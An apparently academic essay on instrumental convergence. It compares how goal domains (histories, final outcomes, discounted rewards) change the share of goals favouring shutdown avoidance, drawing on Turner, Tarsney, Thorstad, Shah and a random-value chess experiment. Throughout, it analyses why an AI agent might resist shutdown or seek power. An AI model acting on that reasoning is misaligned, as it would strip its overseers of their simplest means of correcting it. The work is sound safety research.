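# Goals between pure outcomes and arbitrary histories: how much they weaken claims of instrumental convergence

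## What a goal can be about, and what convergence claims count

Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different goals have reason to take many of the same intermediate steps. On this view, an agent that makes paperclips and one that looks for a cancer cure would both do better by staying in operation, gathering resources and keeping their options open. Researchers who worry about advanced artificial intelligence rely on the claim because it would let them predict the behaviour of a machine whose final goals nobody knows. Its best-known application is to shutdown. If almost any goal is easier to reach while running, then a capable machine with almost any goal has a reason to avoid being shut down.

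How much "almost any goal" covers depends on what a goal can be about. Some goals concern only the outcome, while others also concern how it is reached. For example, a climber who wants to reach the summit on foot would not be satisfied by a helicopter ride to the top. If a goal can be about any sequence of actions, then shutting down immediately serves some goals best, and under one natural way of counting, there are exactly as many of these as there are goals that favour staying on.

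### Kinds of goal

Decision theorists describe a goal with a utility function, which assigns a number to every item in some set, with higher numbers for items the agent likes better. This set is called the goal domain. When an agent does not know which item a choice will produce, it picks the choice with the highest expected utility, which is the average of the items' numbers weighted by their probabilities under that choice.

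A state is a full description of the world at one moment. At each step the agent takes an action and then receives an observation, which may show it all or only part of the state. A history is the full sequence of actions and observations from the first step to the last. An observation history is the same sequence without the actions. A policy specifies the agent's next action after every possible partial history.

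| Goal domain | What receives a value | A coffee robot with such a goal |
|---|---|---|
| Final outcomes | The state in which the world ends up, however it got there | Wants coffee on the desk at the end of the day |
| Time-additive reward | Each state along the way; the values add up, usually with later states discounted | Wants coffee on the desk for as many minutes as possible, the sooner the better |
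| Features | A broad property that many detailed states share | Wants many full cups in the building, no matter where |
| Observation histories | The full sequence of observations, without the actions | Wants its camera to record one particular film of the day |
| Histories | The full sequence of actions and observations | Wants to turn left, see the door, turn right and see the desk, in that order |
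| Outcome with a path term | The final outcome, plus an amount that depends on how it came about | Wants coffee on the desk and minds a little about each door it forces |
| Outcome under path rules | The final outcome, but only among paths that break no rule | Wants coffee on the desk and will not force a door for any amount of it |

Histories are the widest domain in the table. One can rewrite a goal from any other row as a utility function over histories, as long as the history determines which states occurred. For example, a goal about final outcomes is a utility function that gives the same value to all histories with the same ending. Moving to a narrower domain rules out goals that depend on certain differences between histories.

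Theorists have picked different rows. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) gave each state a value and summed the values over time, as is standard in reinforcement learning (machine learning from numerical rewards). In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) objects that theorems about such rewards give only limited support to a claim about agents in general, and he instead works with arbitrary values for final outcomes.

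### What "most goals" means

The conjecture has two usual sources. One is Steve Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), which Alexander Turner calls foundational in his essay *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs* (an MDP, or Markov decision process, is the state-by-state model of a decision problem that reinforcement learning uses). The other is a 2012 article by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Bostrom counts an instrumental value as convergent if attaining it "would increase the chances of the agent's goal being realized" across a wide range of final goals and situations, and he infers that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue it. The usual candidates, as Tarsney lists them, are self-preservation, resources, information, cognitive improvement, open options and the protection of one's final goals. (If someone turns a paperclip maximiser into a paperclip minimiser,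 the world will probably end up with fewer paperclips, so the maximiser has a reason to prevent the change.)

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates two claims in Bostrom's sentence. The first is that money would help with a wide range of goals. The second is that a wide range of agents will pursue it, which is a stronger claim because agents have several goals at once. Thorstad writes that money would serve many of his own goals, but he still would not rob a bank because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. An argument for catastrophe needs a still stronger claim, that agents would pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity.

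If the utility function covers everything an agent cares about and the agent always takes the best available option, there is no gap between what helps its goal and what it does. The counting theorems assume both conditions. Under these assumptions, the agent's scruple about robbery must be part of its utility function, and that scruple is partly a concern with how the agent got the money. So the bank example, which Thorstad offers as a point about agents and goals, is equally an example of a path term.

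The word "most" still needs a definition, because any domain has infinitely many utility functions and nobody can simply count them. Theorists have found two ways around this problem.

One way is to start from a single utility function and reassign its values among the items of the domain. Each result is a permuted variant of the original. Suppose a domain has three outcomes, shutdown, tea and coffee, and a function gives them 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2. Of the six ways to assign these numbers, two give shutdown the 0.9 and four give it to tea or coffee. Turner and colleagues say that an option does at least as well for most goals when, whatever function one starts from, at least as many of the function's variants strictly favour the option as strictly favour the alternative. They compare this to a vote among the variants.

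The other way is to draw the utility function at random. Tarsney sets three conditions on the draw. It must be symmetric, so that every reshuffling of the same values among outcomes is equally likely. It must give some probability to every region of the space of possible utility functions. And it must have zero probability of producing a function that values everything alike, since a system with such a function has in effect no goal. He does not require the values of different outcomes to be independent or uniformly distributed. Drawing each value independently from one fixed distribution is a simple special case, which Turner and colleagues use for their worked calculations, with values uniform between 0 and 1.

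The two methods are closely related. A symmetric draw is equivalent to picking a list of values and then assigning them to the items in random order. So if a choice is best for the same fraction of every function's variants, it is best for a random function with exactly that probability. That fraction is the choice's share. Both methods also count every variant equally, which is a weakness. Turner and colleagues concede in a footnote that people may be more likely to specify some variants than others, and they note elsewhere that designers usually try to specify a good reward function.

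### The shutdown example

A small decision problem is enough to compare the domains. A machine first chooses Off or On, then presses one of 16 keys. If it chooses Off, it enters a permanent end state and stays there whichever key it presses. If it chooses On, it spends one step in a waiting state, where each key leads to a different permanent end state. The problem is deterministic, and the machine knows its rules. A random goal assigns each item of the goal domain a value drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1.

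(It may seem odd that a machine can press keys after Off. Read Off as cutting the machine's influence on the world, with its motors still free to twitch.)

For what share of goals is On the better choice? Say that Off can lead to *a* distinct items of the domain and On to *b* others. The agent wants whichever of the *a* + *b* items has the highest value, and it chooses Off or On according to where that item lies. Ties have probability zero. Since all the values come from the same distribution, no item is likelier than another to come out on top, so each does so with probability 1/(*a* + *b*). Together the items behind On have probability

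*b* / (*a* + *b*).

Any continuous distribution gives the same answer as the uniform one. Counting permuted variants does too, because *a* + *b* different values can be assigned in (*a* + *b*)! ways, and any given item gets the highest value in (*a* + *b* − 1)! of them.

Turner reached nearly the same formula in a different way. In *The More Power At Stake, The Stronger Instrumental Convergence Gets*, he considers an agent that can take candy now or wait and then choose chocolate or a hug. If a function values candy strictly above the other two, swapping the values of candy and chocolate gives a variant for which waiting is best, and swapping those of candy and the hug gives another. For every variant that favors candy, then, at least two favor waiting, so waiting is best for at least two thirds of the variants. More generally, if one set of options contains *n* separate copies of another,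 the larger set is best for at least *n*/(*n* + 1) of the variants.

Turner states the fractional form, *b*/(*a* + *b*), only as a conjecture. It would change little. With 2 end states after dying and 51 after living, 25 copies fit, which gives 25/26, or 96.15 per cent, while the fractional form gives 51/53, or 96.23 per cent. Where outcomes are certain and do not overlap, the argument from the highest value already proves the fractional form, since ties can only add to the goals for which On is among the best choices.

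Certainty is a real restriction, and a case from Tarsney shows what goes wrong without it. One option gives outcomes 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. The alternative leads to a further choice between two lotteries, with probabilities (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) and (1/6, 2/3, 1/6). Each option is best for half of all goals, because the chance of outcome 3 is the same throughout and only the agent's preference between outcomes 1 and 2 matters. Counting lotteries might wrongly suggest that the alternative is best for two thirds of goals.

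The rule also fails if Off and On can lead to the same item. Suppose one of the 16 keys after On switched the machine off. For a goal about end states, On could then never be the worse choice, because an agent that wanted the machine off could achieve that after either choice. On would be strictly better for 15 goals in 16, and the two choices would tie for the rest. Tarsney's own argument for survival works the same way. With a little idealisation, an agent that survives can, by doing nothing, still get whatever would have followed its destruction.

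The most important condition is the symmetric way of counting, and Thorstad makes two objections to it. One is that the count depends on the number of items behind each choice, which is easy to inflate. He replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states (counting sheep, for example) that the agent can move around in but never leave. If there are 160 such resting places behind Off in the shutdown example, On is best for only 16 goals in 176, or one in eleven. A defender of the count can accept that most agents would now enter Dreamland, in which case the danger has an easy fix, or reply that a sophisticated agent would notice that the dream states are much alike and value them alike. Thorstad has some sympathy for the second reply, and it does seem the better one. But if similar states get similar values, then not every reshuffling of the values is equally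 likely, so the symmetry condition no longer holds.

His other complaint is that we can learn little about any actual agent from permuted variants. For example, he values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. If blackmail and murder are added to the list, most reshufflings of his values favour a crime, yet he is no more likely to have turned out a criminal. This seems right as an objection to reading a share as a forecast. Turner has moved some way towards this view. In a 2023 note, he describes his post as correct in its narrow technical claims but "practically irrelevant to alignment" (the effort to give AI systems the goals their makers intend), on the grounds that reward functions are not goals and real policies are not optimal. Shares are still useful for the more modest purpose of comparing domains. If we change only the domain and keep the decision problem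 and the way of counting fixed, any change in the share is due to what goals can be about.

### Arbitrary histories

Now suppose goals range over whole histories. A history records which key the machine pressed, even if the key did nothing, so Off followed by key 3 and Off followed by key 4 are different histories, and a goal can assign them different values. Sixteen histories begin with Off and 16 begin with On, so by the counting rule On is best for 16/32, or half, of goals. If only the end state mattered, On would be best for 16/17 of them.

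The whole drop comes from the 16 ways of pressing dead keys. Hardly anyone cares which dead key a machine presses, and that may well be a good reason to doubt that real goals look like random draws from this domain. But this is a claim about which goals are likely, and one has to argue for it separately.

Turner reaches the same result without probabilities by pairing each history that begins with Off with the history that begins with On and has the same key. If Off is strictly best for a utility function, swapping the values within each pair moves the highest value to a history that begins with On, so On is strictly best for the new variant. Swapping again restores the original function. The swap therefore matches each variant that favours Off with exactly one that favours On, so every function has equally many variants of each kind.

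The number of key presses makes no difference, because with *T* presses there are 16^*T* histories on either side. Turner concludes that optimal behaviour for goals of this kind will tend to look like random twitching. The pairing requires that equally many histories follow each action, which would fail if Off ended the list of actions. It also assumes an environment without chance. Turner suspects that adding chance would not bring back any interesting convergence, but he leaves that case open because the reach of his theorems then depends on the details.

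Rohin Shah, one of Turner's co-authors, has a construction that makes a related point. Take any policy at all. Define a utility function that pays 1 whenever the agent takes the action the policy would take after the history so far, and 0 otherwise:

U(*h*, *a*) = 1 if the policy takes action *a* after history *h*, and 0 if not.

U is the sum of the rewards over all steps. The policy gets 1 at every step, and any departure from it lowers the total, so the policy maximises U. In the shutdown example, the policy "choose Off, then press key 7" gets 2, and no other sequence gets more than 1. If an agent could prolong its own life by departing from the policy, it might make up the lost point later, but giving no reward after the first departure prevents this. Under this construction, a robot that does nothing except twitch perfectly maximises its own utility function.

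So any behaviour is consistent with maximising the expected value of some utility function over histories. It therefore doesn't follow that sufficiently capable agents will avoid shutdown, even if, as a familiar argument claims, they must maximise expected utility because otherwise they would accept series of trades that leave them worse off for certain. That conclusion needs a further premise about what their utility functions cover. Shah thinks people may well build agents for which a suitable premise is true, but he argues that this would be a fact about people and their methods and doesn't follow from any theorem about rational choice.

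Shah's construction is weaker than Turner's swap in one respect. It provides at least one utility function for every behaviour, but such exceptions also exist in narrower domains. For example, a goal that values the Off state above everything else makes Off the best choice even when only end states matter. A claim about most goals can allow for a few such exceptions. In the shutdown example, they make up half of the domain of arbitrary histories, but showing this requires the swap or the counting rule.

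## Goals about the final outcome only

When a goal concerns only the final state of the world, it no longer matters which dead key the machine presses after Off. Off leads to one end state and On leads to 16, so by the counting rule On is the better choice for 16/17 of goals, or about 94 per cent.

If the machine can reach *n* end states through On, then On is better for *n*/(*n* + 1) of goals. That is one half for a single end state, two thirds for 2, 80 per cent for 4 and 99 per cent for 99. Only distinct end states count. If the machine presses two keys after On instead of one, but only the second has any effect, there are still 16 end states and the share stays at 16/17. If every pair of keys leads to its own end state, there are 256 of them and the share rises to 256/257, or 99.6 per cent. If all the keys led to the same end state, the share would be only one half, even though the machine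 would still be running. Under goals of this kind, staying on is valuable only because it gives the machine control over how things end.

The share of goals that favor survival can easily be close to 1. If a surviving machine can settle ten yes-or-no facts about the final state, it can reach 2^10 = 1,024 end states, and Off is best for one goal in 1,025. But the share depends heavily on how finely one describes outcomes, so exactly how close it is to 1 matters little.

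### Coherent preferences over outcomes

The argument that capable agents must maximise expected utility is stronger here than it was for arbitrary histories. It relies on a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern about preferences between lotteries, where a lottery is a list of outcomes with a probability for each. Suppose an agent can compare any two lotteries and its preferences meet three further consistency conditions, one of which is that if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C. Then there is a utility function such that the agent prefers one lottery to another exactly when the first has the higher expected utility.

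Turner used this theorem to show that counting coherent preferences gives the same shares as counting utility functions. If an agent prefers shutdown to tea and tea to coffee, swapping the labels "shutdown" and "tea" throughout its preferences leaves them just as coherent. The utility function that represents the new preferences is the old one with two values swapped. Each relabelled set of preferences therefore leads to the same choice as the matching permuted utility function. So in the shutdown example, 16/17 of coherent preferences over end states favour On.

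This makes coherence evidence about behaviour. Suppose an observer thinks the machine is equally likely to have coherent preferences over end states, drawn symmetrically, or to choose between Off and On by tossing a coin. The observer should expect On with a probability of 72 per cent, and should raise this to 94 per cent on learning that the machine is coherent. If the machine instead chooses Off, the probability that it is coherent drops from one half to 2/19, or about 11 per cent. With preferences over whole histories, both hypotheses give On a probability of one half, so neither coherence nor behaviour is evidence about the other.

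All this assumes that the machine's preferences are about end states, and as Shah argued, no theorem about rational choice guarantees that. The first step, from capability to coherence, is also in some doubt. Tarsney is sceptical of the argument that optimisation weeds out agents that don't maximise expected utility, and treats maximisation as a substantive assumption about his agents.

### When choices have uncertain results

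Turner's argument from copies requires a way to relabel outcomes so that the options available under Off become options available under On. This is always possible when each choice leads to one outcome with certainty, because any end state can be swapped with any other, but it can be impossible when outcomes depend on chance.

Suppose that after On, keys 1 and 2 each lead to end state 1 or 2 with equal probability, keys 3 and 4 each lead to end state 3 or 4 with equal probability, and so on. On now gives a choice of eight coin tosses, while Off still leads to one certain end state. Relabelling can't turn a certain outcome into a coin toss, so the options after On include no copy of the option after Off, and Turner's theorems don't apply.

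One can still compute the share of goals for which On is better if one specifies how the values are drawn. If the value of the Off state is uniform between 0 and 1, it falls below any number *x* in that range with probability *x*, so the share equals the average expected utility of the best coin toss. This is about 79 per cent when all the values are independent and uniform. Estimates based on counting would have been higher, at 8/9 (89 per cent) for coin tosses and 94 per cent for end states.

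Suppose instead that every goal values one end state at nearly 1 and all the others at nearly 0, with each end state equally likely to be the favourite. If the favourite can be reached only through On, a 50% chance of it is much better than none, so On is better for 16/17 of goals after all. Both ways of drawing goals are symmetric and give the same share when outcomes are certain, but their shares differ by 15 percentage points once chance is involved.

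### Comparing sets of lotteries

Tarsney's framework allows for chance from the start. He represents a situation as a finite decision tree, in which the agent chooses at some nodes, chance determines the branch at others with fixed probabilities, and every path ends in one of finitely many outcomes (at least three). A strategy specifies what the agent will do at each of its own nodes, and may be randomised. Each strategy produces a lottery over outcomes. An agent that maximises expected utility evaluates a situation by the full set of lotteries it can choose from there.

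Tarsney then asks which of two situations a random agent would enter. The agent's utility function is drawn from a symmetric distribution of the kind he requires, and the agent breaks ties at random. A ranking of situations is weakly convergent if the agent is always at least as likely to enter the higher-ranked one, strictly convergent if it is always more likely to, and absolutely convergent if it does so with probability 1. These comparisons must hold for every distribution he allows, so no one can pick a distribution afterwards to make a ranking convergent.

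Power, for Tarsney, is the ability to bring about a wider range of lotteries. He makes this precise in four ways.

| Ranking | Situation A gives more power than situation B if | What a random agent does |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | A offers every lottery that B offers, and others too | Is more likely to choose A |
| Interiority | Every lottery in B lies strictly inside A's set, so that from any of them A allows a small shift of probability in every direction | Chooses A with probability 1 |
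| Permuted inclusion | After some relabelling of outcomes, A offers everything B offers, and more | Is at least as likely to choose A |
| Permuted interiority | After some relabelling of outcomes, everything in B lies strictly inside A's set | Is more likely to choose A |

Under inclusion, an agent in A can do anything it could have done in B, so A is never worse. For any lottery that only A offers, some utility function ranks it above everything in B, as do all functions close enough to that one. The draw gives every region of utility functions some probability, so A has a positive probability of being strictly better. Interiority gives the stronger result that A is strictly better for every agent that isn't indifferent between all outcomes. In A, such an agent can start from its favourite lottery in B and move a little probability from an outcome it likes less to one it likes more.

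Permuted inclusion supports only the weak claim. By symmetry, a random agent is as likely to prefer B to a relabelled copy of B as the reverse. A contains that copy plus further lotteries, which can't make it less attractive. But the additions may not attract any agent who wouldn't already have chosen the copy, as in Tarsney's case, where only the preference between outcomes 1 and 2 matters. Permuted interiority rules this out. Agents that are indifferent between B and its copy strictly prefer A to B, because A offers them something better than the copy does. Agents that only very slightly prefer B to the copy therefore prefer A too, which makes a random agent more likely to prefer A than B.

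Several of the usual instrumental goals fit these definitions. Survival ranks above destruction by inclusion, since a survivor can always do nothing. Free information is similar, because an agent that looks before it chooses can ignore what it sees, so it loses no lotteries by looking. This is close to Good's theorem, the 1966 result that free information never has negative value for an expected utility maximiser. Money, energy and computing power come under interiority to the extent that they help with any goal, though Tarsney admits that this takes quite a bit of idealisation.

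The results for inclusion and interiority are elementary, and J. Dmitri Gallow, a philosopher, complains that similar definitions make the claim that power is valuable true but uninteresting. Tarsney replies that the results also bear on how much risk agents will accept. If A is better than B by interiority, every agent that isn't indifferent between all outcomes will accept some small risk of a bad outcome for a chance to be in A. The more serious limit, which he concedes, is that real choices rarely have this structure, since most actions close off some possibilities that others leave open.

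In the shutdown example, nothing the machine does after On can produce the Off state, so inclusion and both kinds of interiority fail. Only permuted inclusion applies, which guarantees just that a random agent is at least as likely to choose On as Off. The counting rule can give the much stronger figure of 16/17 only because every result in the example is certain.

Even a strict guarantee may be very weak. Suppose option B gives an 80 per cent chance of tea and a 10 per cent chance each of coffee and shutdown. Option A gives about an 80 per cent chance of coffee and about a 10 per cent chance each of tea and shutdown, and lets the agent adjust these figures by up to one percentage point in any direction. A has more power by permuted interiority. But agents that clearly prefer tea to coffee will still choose B, and if the values agents assign to the outcomes are independent and uniform, barely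 more than half of agents will choose A.

### Why no ranking covers every choice

All four rankings leave many pairs of situations unranked. Tarsney proves that no numerical measure of power can fill these gaps, because any ranking that covers all pairs will get some of them wrong under some symmetric draw. This rules out, for example, finding the highest probability the agent can give each set of outcomes and averaging over all the sets.

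His proof uses a choice between two kinds of influence, here called a veto and a boost. With ten outcomes, the veto lets the agent rule out one outcome and leaves the other nine with a probability of 1/9 each. The boost lets it raise one outcome to 1/4 and leaves the others at 1/12 each. An agent that is easy to please, with a value of 0 for one outcome and 1 for the rest, gets an expected utility of 1 from the veto and 11/12 from the boost, so it takes the veto. An agent that is hard to please, with a value of 1 for one outcome and 0 for the rest, gets 1/9 from the veto and 1/4 from the boost, so it takes the boost. A symmetric draw can still produce almost only agents of one kind, in which case nearly all of them make the same choice. The averaging measure is about 0.583 for the boost and 0.555 for the veto, so using it would give the wrong prediction for a population that is easy to please.

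So for some choices, we can't predict what an agent will do just from knowing that its goal concerns only final outcomes, even if every outcome is equally likely to be its favourite. We also need to know more about its preferences, such as whether it cares most about avoiding the worst outcome or about getting the best one.

### Near-absolute power

An agent's choice is easier to predict if one of its options gives it almost complete control. Tarsney defines absolute power as the ability to bring about any outcome with probability 1. Whatever its utility function, an agent can't do better than that, so it has no reason to prefer any other situation. Since expected utilities change smoothly as the available lotteries change, near-absolute power is nearly as attractive.

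Suppose the boost gives the chosen outcome a 99 per cent chance and splits the last 1 per cent among the other nine. The boost is then worth 0.99 to the hard-to-please agent, and the veto 0.11. The easy-to-please agent still prefers the veto, but only by about 0.001. So short of absolute power, most agents still decline under some symmetric draws, though they gain almost nothing by declining. This agrees with Tarsney's qualification that near-absolute power will tempt most agents unless their prospects are already very good or the costs of seeking power are very high.

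How much the result predicts therefore depends on the world the agent is in. If future AI systems have a good chance of near-absolute power, Tarsney thinks the gaps in the rankings may matter little. In a world like the present one, where even the most powerful people have rivals and the pursuit of power is risky and rules out a quiet private life, the convergence of power may say little about what an agent will do. (Power in his sense need not come at anyone's expense, either. In a group of friends who would each go along with any pizza topping the others suggest, everyone has absolute power over the pizza.)

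Tarsney leaves it to future work to calculate how often random agents would seek power when they will probably fail and failure is costly. The shutdown example allows a first attempt. Suppose On fails with probability *p*, in which case the machine lands in an extra end state that only failure can produce, and otherwise it can choose among the usual 16. If all values are independent and uniform, On is better for a share of

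(1 − *p*) × 16/17 + *p*/2.

The share is 72 per cent when failure is as likely as success, and 54 per cent when failure has a probability of 90 per cent. It never falls below one half because a symmetric draw is as likely to make the failure state good as bad. If failure leads to the Off state, the risk makes no difference and the share stays at 16/17.

Failure counts as bad only if we also assume that agents generally dislike it, which gives up the symmetry. If every agent values the failure state at 0, On is better for a share (1 − *p*) × 16/17 of goals, which falls below half once *p* exceeds 15/32, or about 47 per cent. So the answer to Tarsney's question depends mostly on how bad we assume failure is, and we can't derive that assumption from ignorance about the agent's goals.

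### Random values in chess

An experiment in computer chess shows a similar effect in a setting not designed to produce it. A chess program typically looks some number of plies (moves by one side) ahead. It gives each position at the end of this search a number, usually an estimate of how good the position is, and works backwards, assuming that it will pick the highest number on its own turns and its opponent will pick the lowest. Beal and Smith (1994) replaced the estimates with random numbers. The program played at random when it searched one ply ahead, but its strength rose rapidly as it searched further.

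A deeper search also finds more checkmates, which helps whatever values the unfinished positions are given. According to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Search with Random Leaf Values*, Beal and Smith therefore used a control program that searched just as deeply but scored every unfinished position as zero and chose at random between equally scored moves. This control was weak, though with five plies it apparently won all 100 games against a player that moved at random. Beal and Smith ignored the fifty-move and repetition rules, and they stopped the few games that reached 200 moves and awarded them to the side with more material.

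They also added a small random number, worth less than a pawn, to an ordinary count of material. The Chessprogramming wiki reports that at five plies, the program with the random number scored 63 per cent against one that added zero instead. When both programs also followed sequences of captures to the end before counting material, the one with the random number scored 97 per cent.

The explanation is similar to the counting rule. Suppose one move leaves the opponent two replies, another leaves four, and each reply gets a random number. The opponent will pick the lowest number available, so the program picks the move whose lowest number is higher. The lowest of all six numbers is behind the second move with probability 4/6, so the program picks the first, more restrictive move two thirds of the time. Levene and Fenner's *The Effect of Mobility on Minimaxing of Game Trees* extends this to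 deeper searches, assuming for simplicity that after a given move all positions at the same depth offer equally many continuations. It proves that one move is more likely to be chosen than another if, at every later turn, it leaves the opponent no more choices and the program no fewer, and the number of choices differs on at least one turn.

Random numbers thus lead the program to seek mobility, that is, more legal moves for itself and fewer for its opponent. Mobility also wins chess games, but this is a separate fact, which Levene and Fenner have to assume in some form. They find that deeper search doesn't always help without further conditions. In *An Answer*, a published reply to a reader, Beal (1994) expected the effect in essentially all games that people like to play. He made a partial exception for Go, where both sides have almost the same number of legal moves and this number shrinks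 steadily. He thought a Go program would also need to count captured stones, but he hadn't tested this.

The experiment supports the idea that search plus arbitrary values can produce a preference for open options, even when no goal concerns them. It is weaker evidence about agents with goals for final outcomes, because the random numbers are assigned to positions a few plies ahead rather than to the ways a game can end, and half of the effect comes from an opponent whose goal is exactly the opposite of the program's.

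In Levene and Fenner's model, two sequences of moves that lead to the same position get separate random numbers, so the program in effect assigns values to short histories. These values still favour mobility, because some chess moves leave more continuations than others. If every position offered the same number of moves, all moves would be equally likely to be chosen, just as Off and On are for a machine that can go on pressing dead keys.

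## Goals that add up rewards over time

A robot that wants coffee on the desk for as many minutes as possible assigns a reward to each state and adds up the rewards of the states it passes through. Its goal depends on only a little more than how the day ends, because when the coffee arrives and how long it stays also matter. How the robot gets from one state to the next doesn't affect the total.

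Reinforcement learning usually discounts later rewards. With a discount factor *g* between 0 and 1, a reward *t* steps away counts *g*^*t* times as much as the same reward now. At *g* = 0.9, a reward ten steps away has about 35 per cent of its full weight. A reward of 1 at every step would add up to 1/(1 − *g*), so multiplying the total by 1 − *g* puts returns on a scale from 0 to 1:

return = (1 − *g*)(*r*₁ + *g* *r*₂ + *g*² *r*₃ + …).

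An agent that maximises average reward considers only long-run reward per step, so it ignores anything temporary. A discounting agent approaches this limit as *g* approaches 1.

### How patience changes the share

In the shutdown example, choosing Off puts the machine immediately into a permanent state with reward *V*, so the return is *V*. Choosing On puts it in the waiting state for one step, with reward *W*, and then in its favourite end state for ever, with reward *M*, so the return is (1 − *g*)*W* + *gM*.

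When all rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, the share of goals for which On is better equals the average return after On, for the same reason as in the coin-toss example. *W* averages 1/2 and the highest of 16 uniform draws averages 16/17, which gives a share of

(1 − *g*)/2 + *g* × 16/17.

If the machine has to wait *k* steps before it can choose an end state, *g*^*k* takes the place of *g*.

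| Discount factor | Choice after 1 step | Choice after 10 steps | Choice after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 72% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.9 | 90% | 65% | 50% |
| 0.99 | 94% | 90% | 66% |

A machine with *g* = 0 compares only the two possible next states, whose rewards are two random draws. A very patient machine behaves almost as if only the end state mattered, and On is then better for nearly 16/17 of goals. Impatient machines value staying on less because they give less weight to the part of the future in which having a choice helps them, not because they are more attached to any particular path.

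The timing of shutdown also matters a little. If Off began with one step in a temporary state that had its own random reward, the share at *g* = 0.5 would be about 80 per cent instead of 72.

### The power-seeking theorems

These figures all assume uniform rewards. Turner and colleagues wanted results that hold for any starting reward function, judged by what most of its permuted variants favor. They describe a policy by its discounted number of visits to each state, because the return is each state's reward times that number, summed over all states. Choosing Off means visiting the Off state at every step. Choosing On and then key 3 means visiting the waiting state once and end state 3 from then on.

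Their theorem for all discount factors has two conditions on a choice between A and B. First, some way of swapping states in pairs must turn every pattern of visits available after A into one available after B. Second, the agent must have no other way to reach the states that follow either choice. If both conditions hold, then for every reward function, at least as many variants favour B, the choice with the larger set of patterns, as favour A. The theorem allows for chance, as long as the probabilities match too.

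The shutdown example doesn't meet the condition about swaps, because no relabelling can turn "one state for ever" into "one state for a single step, then another for ever". Turner and colleagues say that the symmetries they need are hard to satisfy, and without them the conclusion can be false. One example uses *g* = 0.5 and the 18 values 0, 2/3, 8/9, 26/27 and so on, each of which closes two thirds of the remaining gap to 1. With these values, time in a state ranked below Off always loses more reward than time in a state ranked above Off can make up. The machine therefore chooses On only if both the waiting state and its best end state outrank Off. The waiting state outranks Off in half of the variants, but in one variant in 306 the waiting state comes first and Off second, so no end state outranks Off. On is therefore best for 152 variants in every 306, just under half.

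The guarantee returns if we change the example so that the machine can also stay in the waiting state indefinitely. Swapping that state with Off then turns one permanent state into the other, so the theorem applies at every discount factor. With uniform rewards, the extra option raises the share at *g* = 0.5 only from 72.1 to 72.2 per cent.

(In his summary, Thorstad applies this theorem to shutdown in one of Turner and colleagues' own environments, at every discount factor. But there too, the agent only passes through the first state of each room, so the theorem doesn't cover the comparison with shutdown.)

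Their main result about shutdown is for average reward, which replaces discounted visits with the long-run fraction of time the agent spends in each state, so states it only passes through don't count. Suppose one set of long-run patterns contains a relabelled copy of another, and no other pattern that could be optimal shares a state with either set. Then at least as many variants of any reward function favour the larger set. So agents tend not to stay forever in any one particular state when they could stay forever in another, and the tendency is strict when there are two or more alternatives.

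For example, a Pac-Man player about to run into a ghost could enter a permanent "game over" state or turn round and keep thousands of long-run patterns available. Most reward functions favour turning round, even though most of them don't resemble the game's score. The theorem is about where agents end up, so a robot may still cross the middle of a room without settling there. Shutdown is different because the robot can't leave it, so it can avoid ending up there only by never entering.

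Turner and colleagues leave for future work how these results relate to agents that are patient but still discount a little. Even very slight discounting can change which option is best. With the 18 values above, On is best for 16/17 of the variants in the limit as *g* approaches 1, but some variants favour Off until *g* is within about 15 billionths of 1.

### Power and what agents choose

The same paper also gives power a numerical definition. The power of a state *s* is

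(1 − *g*)/*g* × the average of [*V*\*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)],

where *V*\*(*s*) is the highest total discounted reward available from *s*, *R*(*s*) is the reward of *s* itself, and the average runs over some distribution of reward functions. Subtracting *R*(*s*) removes the reward that the agent gets just for being there, over which it has no control.

With uniform rewards, the Off state has a power of 1/2 and the waiting state has a power of 16/17, whatever the discount factor. So On gives patient and impatient machines the same extra power, but impatient machines choose it less often.

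In an example from the paper's appendix, most agents choose the state with less power, even in the limit of full patience. The two states have powers of 3/4 and 2/3, but when rewards are uniformly distributed, going to the more powerful state is optimal for only a third of goals. Turner and colleagues describe the more powerful state as a detour. Power is an average, so a minority of agents that gain a lot can raise it, while each agent counts equally in the share that choose a state. The claim that optimal agents tend to seek power is therefore not true by definition, and one has to check it for each environment.

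These results apply to optimal policies in finite environments where the agent can see the full state. Turner and colleagues expect their main conclusions to generalise, but they say they haven't proved that superintelligent machines will seek power.

### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad (2024) argues in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, an earlier version of his critique, that the theorems support the wrong premise. An argument for catastrophe must show that agents would go as far as disempowering humanity, but shutdown avoidance only explains why a machine that already had that goal would be hard to stop. Showing that agents seek power in the technical sense isn't enough either, because power in that sense is only how well placed an agent is to reach whatever goals it has, and an agent could seek it to save the whales.

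Turner and colleagues can accept most of this. They write that they don't yet understand formally whether or when power-seeking agents tend to disempower others, and they only conjecture that patient agents would accumulate resources at others' expense. Thorstad is right that the conjecture needs more support. He cites Gallow's argument that disempowering people might close off options by leaving fewer agents to interact with. But the result about shutdown doesn't depend on the conjecture. If a machine resists being switched off, its designers lose their simplest way to correct a mistake, even if the machine doesn't aim to disempower people.

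Thorstad also raises what he calls the wise fool problem. The argument requires agents clever enough to overpower humanity, but it represents them with a model that most psychologists consider too simple for human thought. He is unsure how the result carries over to an agent that weighs reasons for and against being shut down.

This objection only partly applies to the theorems, because they assume nothing about how an agent thinks. They cover any agent that always chooses what maximises some sum of state rewards, whether it chooses by reflection, trial and error or instinct. It is still unclear whether a sophisticated agent's preferences would have this form. If it thinks it should accept shutdown because it gave its word, its reason is a past event, which a reward for its present state may not capture.

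A third complaint, that the theorems are neutral about designers, is close to his point about the old lady. Permuted variants matter only if slightly different designers or training could easily have produced them, and the theorems don't show this. Turner and colleagues think that even designers who try to specify a good reward function may find it hard to avoid incentives for harmful power-seeking. This seems plausible, but as Thorstad says, it needs an argument, and counting variants can't show how hard it would be for designers to pick out the harmless ones.

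### What a sum of rewards can't express

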